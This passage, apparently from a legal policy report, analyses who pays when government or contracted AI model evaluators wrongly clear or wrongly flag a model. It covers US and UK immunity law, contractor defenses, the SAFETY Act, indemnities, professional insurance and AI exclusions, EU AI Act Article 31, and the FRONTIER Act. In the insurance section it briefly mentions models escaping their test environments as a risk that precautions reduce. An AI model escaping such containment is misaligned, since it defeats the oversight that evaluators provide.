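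Two farming cases show how uncertain this is. In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), an appeals court upheld compensation for turkey farmers whose healthy flock became almost worthless under an avian flu quarantine. In *Rose Acre Farms v. United States* (2009), the same court refused to compensate an egg producer for restrictions meant to prevent salmonella. A developer whose safe model is held back by the government as a precaution is much like the turkey farmers. However, if the developer expects to release the model after 60 days, the model has lost much less of its value than the flock did, and the Supreme Court held in 2002 that even a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking. An advisory report would support an even weaker claim, because it leaves the developer free to sell the model.

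Congress can also authorize payment in a particular case, though few developers could count on this. After the FDA wrongly found pesticide in spinach grown by the Mizokami family, Congress passed a special law that let them sue, and a court awarded them damages in 1969.

### Suing under the testing agreement

A developer could also sue for breach of its agreement with CAISI. Contract claims against the United States for more than $10,000 normally go to the Court of Federal Claims, and the FTCA's exceptions do not apply to them. The developer would still have to point to a specific broken promise and some sign that the agreement allows damages.

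CAISI's first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were memoranda of understanding, which often state intentions without creating enforceable promises. NIST announced them in 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI has since renegotiated them, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Their liability terms are unconfirmed.

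Such terms might resemble the standard template in NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), which promises only "reasonable efforts," gives no warranty, and lets either party end the agreement if they cannot settle a dispute. CAISI uses this type of agreement with at least one partner, the data company Scale AI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

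The template also requires the company to cover the government's losses from the company's use of NIST's research. If a developer signed an agreement with this clause, released a model because CAISI had cleared it, and the model injured a patient, the government could argue that the developer must reimburse any damages the government paid to the patient. The developer would answer that a test report is not the kind of research the clause was meant to cover.

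A separate form, NIST's *ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) Data Transfer Agreement*, covers a research program that tests outside companies' chatbots. It says the tests are not for oversight or certification, so a company would have difficulty showing that it reasonably treated the result as a clearance. It also makes liability subject to the FTCA and the Anti-Deficiency Act. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids agencies from promising money that Congress has not provided, so CAISI could not normally give a developer an unlimited indemnity.

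Confidentiality is again the promise most likely to support a claim. In 2008 a judge of the Court of Federal Claims found that the Air Force had broken a cooperative research agreement by disclosing a company's proprietary information.

### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI is part of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, a claimant can sue the government for its employees' torts much as if it were a private employer. The Act has no general exception for discretionary decisions or misrepresentation, so AISI relies mainly on the ordinary limits of negligence law for protection.

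The UK Supreme Court explained those limits in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018). Two police officers trying to arrest a suspected drug dealer on a busy street knocked over Elizabeth Robinson, a passer-by. The police had to compensate her because they had caused the injury themselves. Public authorities generally owe the same duties as private people, so they are liable for harm they cause but usually not for failing to protect someone from a third party. Exceptions include cases in which the authority accepted responsibility for the victim or made the danger worse.

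The patient's claim would have to fit one of these exceptions because criminals carried out the attack. *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024) shows how difficult that can be. Police put up a warning sign at an icy road after an accident, then removed it when they left. A driver died there soon afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the police were not liable because they had left the road no more dangerous than they had found it. AISI could similarly argue that it had not increased the danger if the developer would have released the model anyway. Its position would be worse if it knew that the developer had cancelled its own hacking tests in reliance on AISI's.

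English courts have set two conflicting precedents for a developer complaining of a false alarm. In *Welton v North Cornwall District Council* (1996), a food inspector made the owners of a guest house carry out expensive and largely unnecessary building work, and the council had to compensate them. In *Harris v Evans* (1998), a safety inspector's advice led local councils to stop a bungee-jumping business from using its crane. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed the business no duty of care, partly because such a duty might make inspectors too cautious about reporting danger. AISI has no comparable power to close a business, so the developer would have to show that AISI accepted responsibility for its advice.

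The two countries differ more on liability for published findings. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If the assessment had contained a false and damaging statement about the company, the FTCA would have barred a defamation claim against the United States. The 1947 Act would not have barred a claim against the British government, but Moonshot would have had to show serious financial loss and overcome AISI's defenses.

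As in the United States, a judge reviewing a British public decision can cancel it but cannot award damages just because it was unlawful. A claimant who wants money may allege misfeasance in public office, the deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. In *Three Rivers District Council v Bank of England* (2000), depositors sued the Bank for licensing BCCI, a fraudulent bank that collapsed in 1991, and failing to close it. The House of Lords held that they had to prove that officials either meant to harm them or acted while knowing, or not caring, that their conduct was unlawful and would probably cause such losses. BCCI's liquidators abandoned the case in November 2005 after nearly two years in court. An honest mistake in an AI test would not meet this standard.

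The depositors had to prove so much because a statute protected the Bank from ordinary negligence claims. Similarly, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 protects the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, from damages for its official work unless it acted in bad faith or violated human rights law. No equivalent is confirmed for AISI, which ministers created in 2023 without a statute of its own.

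### Should government evaluators be immune?

Supporters of immunity say that testers should be able to report a danger without calculating the damages they could face for a wrong answer. They also argue that judges are badly placed to decide how an agency should divide its budget, and that taxpayers should not insure AI developers against lost profits. The last argument is the most convincing, since a developer can set aside money for a delay and has usually chosen to submit its model.

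A permanent federal fund pays most court awards against the United States, so a judgment against CAISI would not normally come out of its $15 million. This weakens the argument about public funds in CAISI's case. It also weakens the case for liability as a deterrent, because neither the careless tester nor the institute would ordinarily pay.

The best argument against immunity is that it leaves injured people to bear the losses from a mistake made on the public's behalf. The hospital patient did not choose the evaluator and could not have negotiated a better contract. If the developer is insolvent and the criminals cannot be found, the patient may receive nothing, even though a private evaluator that made the same mistake might have had to pay. Governments that hire private companies to do the testing must also decide whether to extend immunity to them.

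The British government has combined immunity with compensation at least once. When the investment firm London Capital & Finance collapsed in 2019, investors could not sue the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for negligence because the regulator was immune. After an independent inquiry criticized the FCA's supervision of the firm, the government paid eligible investors 80 percent of what they had put in, up to £68,000 each.

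## Private contractors evaluating models for a government

An agency can also hire a private company to test AI models. If the company carelessly cleared the model that criminals used against the hospital, it would probably claim derivative immunity, which protects contractors from suit for doing what the government validly told them to do. Contractors do not automatically share the government's immunity, and two 2026 Supreme Court decisions made derivative immunity harder to use.

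It is unconfirmed whether any US agency has hired a private company to decide if a model has crossed a capability threshold. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, agencies do their own classified assessments of hacking ability, which the president ordered in 2026. But CAISI has a small budget and may well want outside help.

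### Dikes on the Missouri River

The W. A. Ross Construction Company built dikes in the Missouri River under a federal contract to improve navigation. The dikes pushed the current towards the Nebraska bank, where it washed away perhaps 95 acres of the Yearsley family's land. The company also sped up the erosion with the paddle wheels of its steamboats, but the land would have washed away anyway.

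In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the company was not liable. A contractor has this protection on two conditions:

- **Valid authority.** The government had the legal power to order the work and properly gave that authority to the contractor.
- **Compliance.** The contractor stayed within the authority it received.

In *Yearsley*, Congress had authorized the dikes, and federal officers had directed the work. The Court added that the family could seek compensation from the government if the erosion amounted to a taking of property. The hospital patient cannot seek compensation this way, because a bodily injury caused by criminals is not a taking. The patient could argue that *Yearsley* should protect a contractor only when the government offers compensation, but the Court did not list this as a condition when it described the defense in 2026.

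### Text messages to the wrong people

The advertising agency Campbell-Ewald ran a recruiting campaign for the US Navy. The Navy approved text messages only to young adults who had agreed to receive such advertising. In May 2006 a subcontractor sent a message to more than 100,000 people. One of them, Jose Gomez, was nearly 40 and said he had never agreed to receive it. He sued under a federal law that allows at least $500 for each unwanted message.

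In *Campbell-Ewald Company v. Jose Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to give Campbell-Ewald, a government contractor, derivative immunity. A contractor has no such immunity if it violates both federal law and the government's explicit instructions, as Gomez alleged Campbell-Ewald had. The company could also be liable for its subcontractor's violation. An AI evaluator that hires freelancers to write test prompts might therefore be liable for their mistakes.

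By contrast, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the immunity of a contractor that made automated calls about health insurance for a federal agency. The trial judge had found that the contractor followed the agency's instructions "to a T", according to the law firm Wiley's *Fourth Circuit Opinion Defines Derivative Sovereign Immunity Doctrine*.

### A defense that has to wait for trial

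GEO Group runs an immigration detention center in Colorado for the federal government. It required detainees to clean the common areas without pay, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and paid them $1 a day for other work. Alejandro Menocal, a former detainee, sued in 2014, alleging forced labor and unjust enrichment. The trial judge found that GEO had developed these policies itself and that its contract contained no instruction to adopt them, according to the opinion on FindLaw. GEO appealed before trial.

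The Supreme Court heard *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal et al* in November 2025 and ruled against GEO on February 25, 2026. All nine justices agreed that *Yearsley* gives a contractor a defense to liability, not an immunity from being sued. A contractor that loses a *Yearsley* argument before trial normally cannot appeal until after the trial. The term "derivative immunity", which lawyers still use, is therefore misleading.

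Not having a right to an early appeal could matter almost as much to a small evaluator as the final verdict. When the Supreme Court ruled, Menocal's suit was more than eleven years old and had not reached trial. Walsh, Sacilotto and colleagues (2026), in *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 1*, expect more lawsuits against contractors and a stronger position for plaintiffs in settlement talks. Trial judges can still permit an early appeal on an important legal question, but Walsh and colleagues note that they rarely do.

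### A bombing at Bagram

In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people. The Army had approved him for work on the base despite knowing about his past involvement with the Taliban. He worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a US company. Fluor was supposed to escort him outside his work site, but on the day of the attack he went undetected for nearly an hour. The Army also found that lax supervision had let him borrow tools to build the bomb.

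Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted Nayeb, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. He sued Fluor for negligence, but two lower courts held that federal law barred suits over such combat-zone work even if the contractor had disobeyed the military.

The Supreme Court disagreed, ruling six to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* on April 22, 2026, that the suit could continue because the government had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct Hencely complained of. Without a federal statute, contractors ordinarily have a constitutional defense only when someone sues them "precisely for accomplishing what the Federal Government requested." The Court did not decide whether Fluor had been negligent.

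If work in a war zone does not protect a contractor that disobeys instructions, an AI evaluator is unlikely to escape liability just because its tests concerned national security. Justice Alito warned in his dissent that Fluor would blame the military and demand sensitive documents to support its case. An evaluator that ran classified tests might likewise need its classified instructions to prove that it followed them, and the government could try to keep them out of court.

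### The helicopter hatch

Contractors have a separate defense when state law would have required them to do something different from what the government ordered. In April 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia. Its copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the manufacturer should not have designed the escape hatch to open outwards, against the water pressure. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

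In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a manufacturer is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The manufacturer warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

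The first two conditions are meant to ensure that a government official, and not just the manufacturer, considered the disputed feature. They protect the same kind of policy judgment as the discretionary function exception, which would have barred a suit against the government itself. Without the third condition, manufacturers might hide risks to keep a contract. The Court sent the case back because it was unclear whether the appeals court had decided facts that belonged to the jury.

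The defense does not cover choices the government left to the contractor. For example, if an agency specifies only an air conditioner's cooling capacity, the manufacturer can comply with the contract and still add a safety feature that state law requires.

It is uncertain whether an AI evaluator could use the *Boyle* defense, because evaluators sell a service. Walsh and colleagues report that three federal appeals courts have applied the defense to civilian contracts, while the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has generally limited it to military equipment. In *Hencely*, the Supreme Court pointed out that *Boyle* concerned the purchase of equipment, not the performance of a service.

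### Two contracts for the same evaluation

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a model's hacking ability has crossed a capability threshold. It could write a detailed contract that lists 50 tasks, supplies the prompts and tools, and requires 200 attempts at each task with the model's safeguards removed. If the model completed at least ten tasks, the contractor would have to report that it had crossed the threshold. Or the agency could write an open contract that asks the contractor to choose suitable methods and report its own judgment.

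In both cases the contractor runs the same tests, the model completes seven tasks, and the contractor clears it. An expert later shows that better tools, already available at the time, would have let the model complete 20.

Under the detailed contract, the contractor can argue that the agency chose the tools and the pass mark, which is a good *Yearsley* defense. Under the open contract, nobody told it to use weak tools. It could have fulfilled the contract with better ones, so its position is like that of the air conditioner's manufacturer.

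Even the detailed contract would not protect the contractor from every mistake:

| Mistake under the detailed contract | Is the contractor protected? |
|---|---|
| It followed the protocol, but the required tools were too weak | Probably, under *Yearsley* |
| It made 80 attempts at a task instead of 200 | No, because it disobeyed its instructions |
| It knew the tools were too weak and did not tell the agency | Not under *Boyle*, and *Yearsley* is uncertain |
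| It overlooked a software fault, and the contract did not mention such checks | Probably not, because the agency had not told it to skip them |

An agency might prefer to have the contractor propose tests for the agency to approve. This can work under *Boyle*, since the Supreme Court accepted that a contractor may develop a design that the government then adopts. But the agency has to actually review the tests before approving them, as a case about Hurricane Katrina shows.

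Before Hurricane Katrina, Washington Group International cleared an industrial site near the New Orleans levees for the Army Corps of Engineers and filled the holes left by its digging. Residents alleged that the poor filling let water seep under the levees. The company had submitted detailed plans to the Corps, which commented on them, rejected one as too expensive and suggested using soil from the site. In *In re Katrina Canal Breaches Litigation* (2010), the Fifth Circuit nevertheless rejected the company's government contractor defense, because the Corps had required the fill to be clean and free of debris but had not specified its composition, and the evidence suggested that the Corps had considered only the cost. The company still won in 2013 because the trial judge found that its work had not caused the levees to fail.

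By the same reasoning, an AI evaluator whose tools were too weak would need evidence that the agency had considered the choice of tools. A signature on a 60-page test plan would probably not be enough.

A contractor's legal protection for carrying out government orders conflicts with its credibility as an evaluator. Readers trust an external evaluator partly because it can choose a harder test when a model passes an easy one, and can report a danger that nobody asked about. Either choice makes it harder to argue that the evaluator only carried out orders. A contractor that follows a detailed protocol is safer from lawsuits, but an agency that wanted a model cleared could write a protocol the model was sure to pass.

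The agency could reduce the conflict by asking for two separate findings. The contractor would run a fixed set of tests and report the scores, then give its own judgment based on any further tests it considered necessary. It could use *Yearsley* to defend the scores but would need insurance or some other protection for its judgment, which an injured patient would naturally focus on.

The conflict also affects liability for false alarms. The FTCA's misrepresentation exception protects the United States but not its contractors. A developer that cannot sue the government over a false alarm could therefore sue the contractor, but it would face the same obstacles as in a suit against any other private evaluator.

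### When no evaluator has to pay

The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) generally does not make the United States liable for the negligence of independent contractors. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that the Act excludes contractors from its definition of a federal agency. To apply this exclusion, courts usually ask whether the government supervised the contractor's daily work. In *Autery v. United States* (2005), the Ninth Circuit applied the principle that detailed contract terms generally do not remove the exclusion, so accepting a strict test protocol does not by itself make a contractor part of the government.

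This can leave the patient without anyone to sue over the clearance. Under the detailed contract, *Yearsley* may protect the contractor because the agency chose the tests, and the discretionary function exception may protect the agency because choosing them was a policy judgment. Under the open contract, the patient can sue the contractor but normally cannot make the United States pay for the contractor's mistake. If the contractor has $2 million and no insurance, it cannot pay for most of a $20 million injury. The patient can still sue the developer under either contract, but the developer may be insolvent.

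Congress has sometimes solved this problem by making the United States the defendant, as it did for contractors that tested atomic weapons and for staff at certain federally funded health centers. When people sued over radiation from the atomic tests, the discretionary function exception, which protects the government's policy judgments, defeated many of their claims. The health center model helps patients more, because a doctor's ordinary mistake is rarely a policy judgment. A similar law for AI evaluators would help the hospital patient only if Congress also limited the exception.

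### The SAFETY Act

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress worried that companies would not sell anti-terrorism products for fear of enormous claims if the products failed. The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits those claims for products and services that the Department of Homeland Security approves. The Department of Homeland Security offers two levels of protection:

- **Designation.** The seller's liability cannot exceed the amount of insurance that the department requires it to carry. Claimants can sue only in federal court and cannot recover punitive damages. Designation usually lasts five years.
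- **Certification.** The seller can also use the government contractor defense, even if its customers are private. Under the statute, a claimant can defeat the defense only by proving that the seller deceived the department when it applied.

Suppose the department designated an AI evaluation service and required $10 million of insurance. If terrorists then used a wrongly cleared model to injure five patients, each with losses of $20 million, the evaluator would owe them at most $10 million in total.

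The department has approved products that resemble AI evaluation in some respects. Its list of *Approved Technologies* includes software and services from ARES Security that assess how vulnerable a building is to attack. The security company Evolv has a designation for an AI system that screens bags. Neither evaluates AI models, and it is unconfirmed whether the department has approved any service that does.

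The Act would also leave large gaps. It applies only to attacks that the Secretary of Homeland Security determines to be acts of terrorism, so it might not apply when criminals shut down a hospital for ransom. It does not cover a developer's losses from a false alarm, or an accident in which a model acts without a human attacker. The department must agree to significant changes to an approved service, and an AI evaluator may have to change its methods every few months.

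### Government indemnities

An agency can also promise to pay what its contractor owes to injured people. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* notes that contractors can seek this indemnity only to the extent their contract permits. The Anti-Deficiency Act usually prevents an agency from promising unlimited indemnity, but a 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, allows exceptions for unusually hazardous or nuclear risks in contracts that support national defense. The Army used the law in 1998 to protect the manufacturer of its anthrax vaccine.

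CAISI's parent department, the Department of Commerce, can use the 1958 law to indemnify a contractor. It would have to decide that the evaluation supported national defense and that the risk was unusually hazardous. The case for this seems plausible for testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon, but weaker for a general review of a developer's safety measures. No such indemnity for an AI evaluator is confirmed.

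Before starting work, the contractor should get a written promise that the government will reimburse it for legal claims. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse two manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, for what they had paid to settle veterans' claims. The manufacturers had followed the government's specifications, but their contracts did not contain an implied promise of reimbursement.

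An indemnity is better for the patient than immunity because the patient can still recover from the contractor, and the government supplies money that a small evaluator would not have. However, the contractor may have less reason to be careful when the government pays. The agency could reduce this problem by making the contractor pay the first part of any claim and by excluding deliberate misconduct from the indemnity.

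## Insurance for evaluators and the EU's compulsory cover

An evaluator without a government indemnity would normally protect itself with professional liability insurance, which pays claims that a professional's work was negligent. Americans often call it errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, and the British call it professional indemnity insurance. A small evaluator's policy may be worth more than all its other assets, so the policy's terms largely determine how much an injured person can collect.

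### How a policy works

Four terms determine most of what the insurer pays:

- **Limit.** This is the most the insurer will pay, usually for one claim and also for all claims in a year.
- **Deductible.** The evaluator pays this first part of each claim itself.
- **Defense costs.** The insurer normally pays the evaluator's lawyers. In many US policies these payments use up the limit, so a long case leaves less for the claimant.
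- **Exclusions.** Most policies exclude fraud, and many exclude promises that go beyond reasonable care, such as a guarantee that a finding is correct.

Professional policies are usually "claims-made", meaning the insurer pays under the policy in force when somebody makes the claim. Suppose an evaluator clears a model in 2027, criminals use it against a hospital in 2028, and a patient sues in 2029. The 2029 policy applies, provided it covers work done in 2027. If the insurer added an AI exclusion at the 2029 renewal, the evaluator would have no cover, even though it was insured when it tested the model. Many policies let the evaluator avoid this by reporting the attack to its insurer in 2028, so that a later lawsuit counts as a 2028 claim.

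An evaluator that closes in 2028 has no 2029 policy. It would need an extended reporting period, often called tail cover, which lets it report later claims about earlier work. A nonprofit that closes because its grants have run out may not be able to afford tail cover.

The claims discussed so far would fare differently under a typical policy:

| Claim against the evaluator | Would professional liability insurance normally pay? |
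|---|---|
| A bank lost money by relying on a careless clearance | Yes |
| A developer lost sales because of a careless false alarm | Yes, unless the claim depends on a guarantee of accuracy |
| A developer wants its fee back | Usually not |
| A developer sues for defamation or a breach of confidentiality | Depends on the policy |
| A patient suffered brain damage after a careless clearance | Often not in the United States |
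| An investor relied on test results that the evaluator invented | No, once a court has found fraud |

The patient's claim is hard to insure because many US professional policies exclude bodily injury, while general liability policies cover it but often exclude professional services. A guide for risk managers by the insurer Chubb assigns negligent advice to professional policies and harm to consumers to general liability. An evaluator with both policies could therefore find that neither pays the patient. Engineers, whose mistakes often injure people, can buy professional policies that include bodily injury, and an AI evaluator should ask for the same.

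### Insurers exclude AI

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a private body that writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes them. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and completed work.

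The third form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. US courts usually read that phrase broadly, so an insurer could invoke the exclusion even against an evaluator that only tested the model. ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Nearly every frontier model fits this definition.

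Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. An insurer can get approval for an exclusion without using it. In July 2026 Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that nobody yet knew how broad insurers' exclusions would be or which types of policy would contain them.

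Later reports were worse for evaluators. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that AI exclusions were spreading through E&O policies as well as general liability. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) had reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. This omission can help the evaluator, since US courts tend to interpret unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it. But the evaluator might have to sue its insurer while defending itself against the patient.

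John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). EconoFact points out that insurers may find it hard to prove that AI had any part in a cyberattack. This difficulty would help an AI evaluator little, because its entire business concerns AI. An exclusion could remove almost all of an evaluator's cover even if it removed only a small part of an accountant's.

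### New cover for AI risks

Some insurers now sell policies for AI risks, mainly to companies that build or use AI. Weil (2026) notes in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and that underwriters at Lloyd's of London cover losses from chatbots' errors. No insurer is confirmed to sell a policy specifically for external evaluators, so an evaluator would probably have to start with an ordinary errors and omissions (E&O) policy and negotiate a clause that expressly covers testing AI models.

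Even the largest developers cannot insure themselves fully. OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to people cited in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, though another person said the figure was much lower. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of October 26, 2026 that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Its insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers' *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026).

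If an evaluator relies on a developer's indemnity instead of its own insurance, a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the developer would also make the indemnity nearly worthless. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject insurers' requests for exclusions quickly, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit AI cover. That would make the indemnity more reliable, up to the limit of the developer's policy.

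### Article 31 of the AI Act

The AI Act requires notified bodies to have "appropriate liability insurance" for their assessments (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 31*). A notified body is exempt if its member state assumes the liability under national law or is itself directly responsible for the assessment.

The article sets no minimum sum and does not define "appropriate". It is unconfirmed whether any member state has set its own minimum for AI certifiers.

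The medical device rules contain the same duty and exceptions, but give more detail on how much cover a certifier needs. Under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the value of the insurance must match the amount of work the certifier does, the countries where it works and the risks of the devices it certifies. The policy must also cover cases in which the certifier has to suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate, which protects it if a manufacturer sues over the decision. The rules don't set a minimum sum either, even though TÜV Rheinland was already facing thousands of claims over PIP implants when the regulation was adopted in 2017.

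Certifiers often belong to larger groups, and the parent company may buy one policy for the whole group. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states, accepts this in its *Questions and answers* (2025), but only if the certifier can claim directly from the insurer. Otherwise the certifier could lose its protection if the parent became insolvent or refused to claim. The guidance is not legally binding and does not apply to the AI Act, though an authority checking an AI certifier's insurance could sensibly ask that the certifier have the same right.

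The EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, but not the insurance duty. An amendment to the AI Act entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review. The current dates are:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 31, including the insurance duty | August 2, 2025 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as biometric systems | December 2, 2027 |
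| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new dates apply to the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The insurance requirement in Article 31 is in the fourth section, so a company that wants to become a notified body needs insurance before most of the requirements it will check apply to its clients.

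Under Article 31, an evaluator that decides whether a biometric system meets the Act's requirements must be insured. The article does not cover external evaluators that test general-purpose models under the EU's Code of Practice, so one that reports whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon need not be insured.

### A $1 billion loss and a $10 million policy

Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million from a contract and carelessly clears a model. Criminals use the model to attack hospitals and water companies, causing losses of $1 billion. The developer is insolvent, nobody can find the criminals, and a court holds the evaluator liable for the whole amount.

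The evaluator has a policy with a $10 million limit and a $250,000 deductible, and no exclusion applies. Defense costs count against the limit. The evaluator also has $4 million in assets, including its fee from the contract. Its lawyers cost $3 million. The evaluator pays the first $250,000 and the insurer pays the rest.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Insurance limit | $10.00 million |
| Defense costs paid by the insurer | −$2.75 million |
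| Evaluator's assets after it pays the deductible | +$3.75 million |
| **Paid to victims** | **$11.00 million** |
| **Losses that stay with victims** | **$989.00 million** |

The insurer pays $10 million in total, and the evaluator loses all of its $4 million. The victims recover just over 1 percent of their losses, and those who settle early may use up the insurance before others have sued. With a $50 million limit, the victims would still recover only about 5 percent.

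A rule limiting the evaluator's liability to its share of the fault would make no difference here. If the court assigned the evaluator 15 percent, it would owe $150 million, but it and its insurer could still pay only $11 million.

Insuring the whole loss would be too expensive for this evaluator. If such a disaster had a one in 1,000 chance each year, the average annual cost would be $1 million, or half the contract fee. The insurer would add its expenses, its profit and a large margin for uncertainty about that probability.

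The same policy works much better for a false alarm. The developer whose release was delayed by 60 days could prove a loss of $9.33 million. If the contract had no liability cap and the evaluator's lawyers again cost $3 million, the insurer would pay $7.25 million of the award and the evaluator would pay the remaining $2.08 million. With a cap equal to the $400,000 fee in that example, the insurer could pay the whole award.

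### Should insurers choose the evaluators?

Weil wants developers to carry compulsory liability insurance, with insurers checking the models themselves or hiring evaluators to do it. He argues that a developer that picks and pays its own evaluator will prefer a lenient one, much as sellers of securities sought generous credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer that accepts a careless clearance has to pay for the harm that follows. It also has a reason not to exaggerate the danger, since the developer can switch to a cheaper insurer.

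Weil's main historical example is UL, the product tester sued in *Hempstead*. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they needed to know whether electrical equipment would start fires in the buildings they insured. Manufacturers now pay UL for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it could burn, so they want a safety mark they can trust. Many of the people a frontier model could harm are not its customers, so he expects market pressure on AI evaluators to be weaker.

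The history supports Weil's point about incentives, but fire insurers had an advantage that AI insurers lack. They insured many separate buildings and learned from frequent fires which equipment was dangerous. There are only a few frontier developers, and they have not yet had the kind of catastrophe that capability thresholds are meant to prevent.

Weil answers that insurers have often covered new risks, including satellites, cyberattacks and nuclear reactors, without a record of past losses. They need only a price they are willing to accept, and they can charge more when a model is hard to evaluate. The nuclear example supports this only in part, because when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers offered only $60 million of cover for each reactor, and the government promised up to $500 million more.

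Claims that arrive together are also a problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year on average and very rarely more than $20 million. If all 1,000 use the same AI model and lose money only when a fault in it affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve.

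In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for such losses. It also wants governments to license IVOs, whose audits would help insurers set prices. Weil would have the insurers do the verifying instead. He suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, which would give each a reason to care about its rivals' safety.

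The most serious objection is the size of a possible catastrophe. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Weil accepts that no insurer could pay for an AI disaster on that scale. An insurer with $10 billion loses no more in a $16 trillion disaster than in a $10 billion one, so its premiums will not reflect the difference. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the most extreme risks.

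This weakens Weil's proposal when it is applied to the dangers that many capability thresholds address. Weil replies that the same precautions, such as preventing models from escaping their test environments, reduce both ordinary and catastrophic losses. His reply is plausible for hacking, where small attacks are common and insurers can learn from the claims. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because an insurer may see no small claims before a very large one.

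Compulsory insurance could also make false alarms more harmful. If a developer cannot operate without cover and every insurer relies on the same mistaken finding, a safe model may stay off the market. Weil says the system is working when premiums force a developer to slow down, but that is true only if the insurers have judged the risk correctly.

Evaluators would still need protection from lawsuits under his plan. If an insurer hired an evaluator, covered a model because the evaluator had cleared it, and then paid a claim over an attack, it could sue the evaluator under their contract. Unlike most readers of a system card, the insurer would have little difficulty proving that it relied on the finding. The evaluator would therefore need a liability cap in its contract with the insurer, as it does now in its contract with a developer.

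## The FRONTIER Act's immunity for licensed verification organizations

In the example of the $1 billion attack, the evaluator's $10 million insurance policy and all its assets covered about 1 percent of the victims' losses. The FRONTIER Act would stop most victims of a disaster that large from suing a licensed evaluator. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23. The bill has not become law, and Trahan has since revised it.

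### What a licensed organization assesses

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) places its heaviest duties on "very large" developers, defined as companies that over three years have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each must hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

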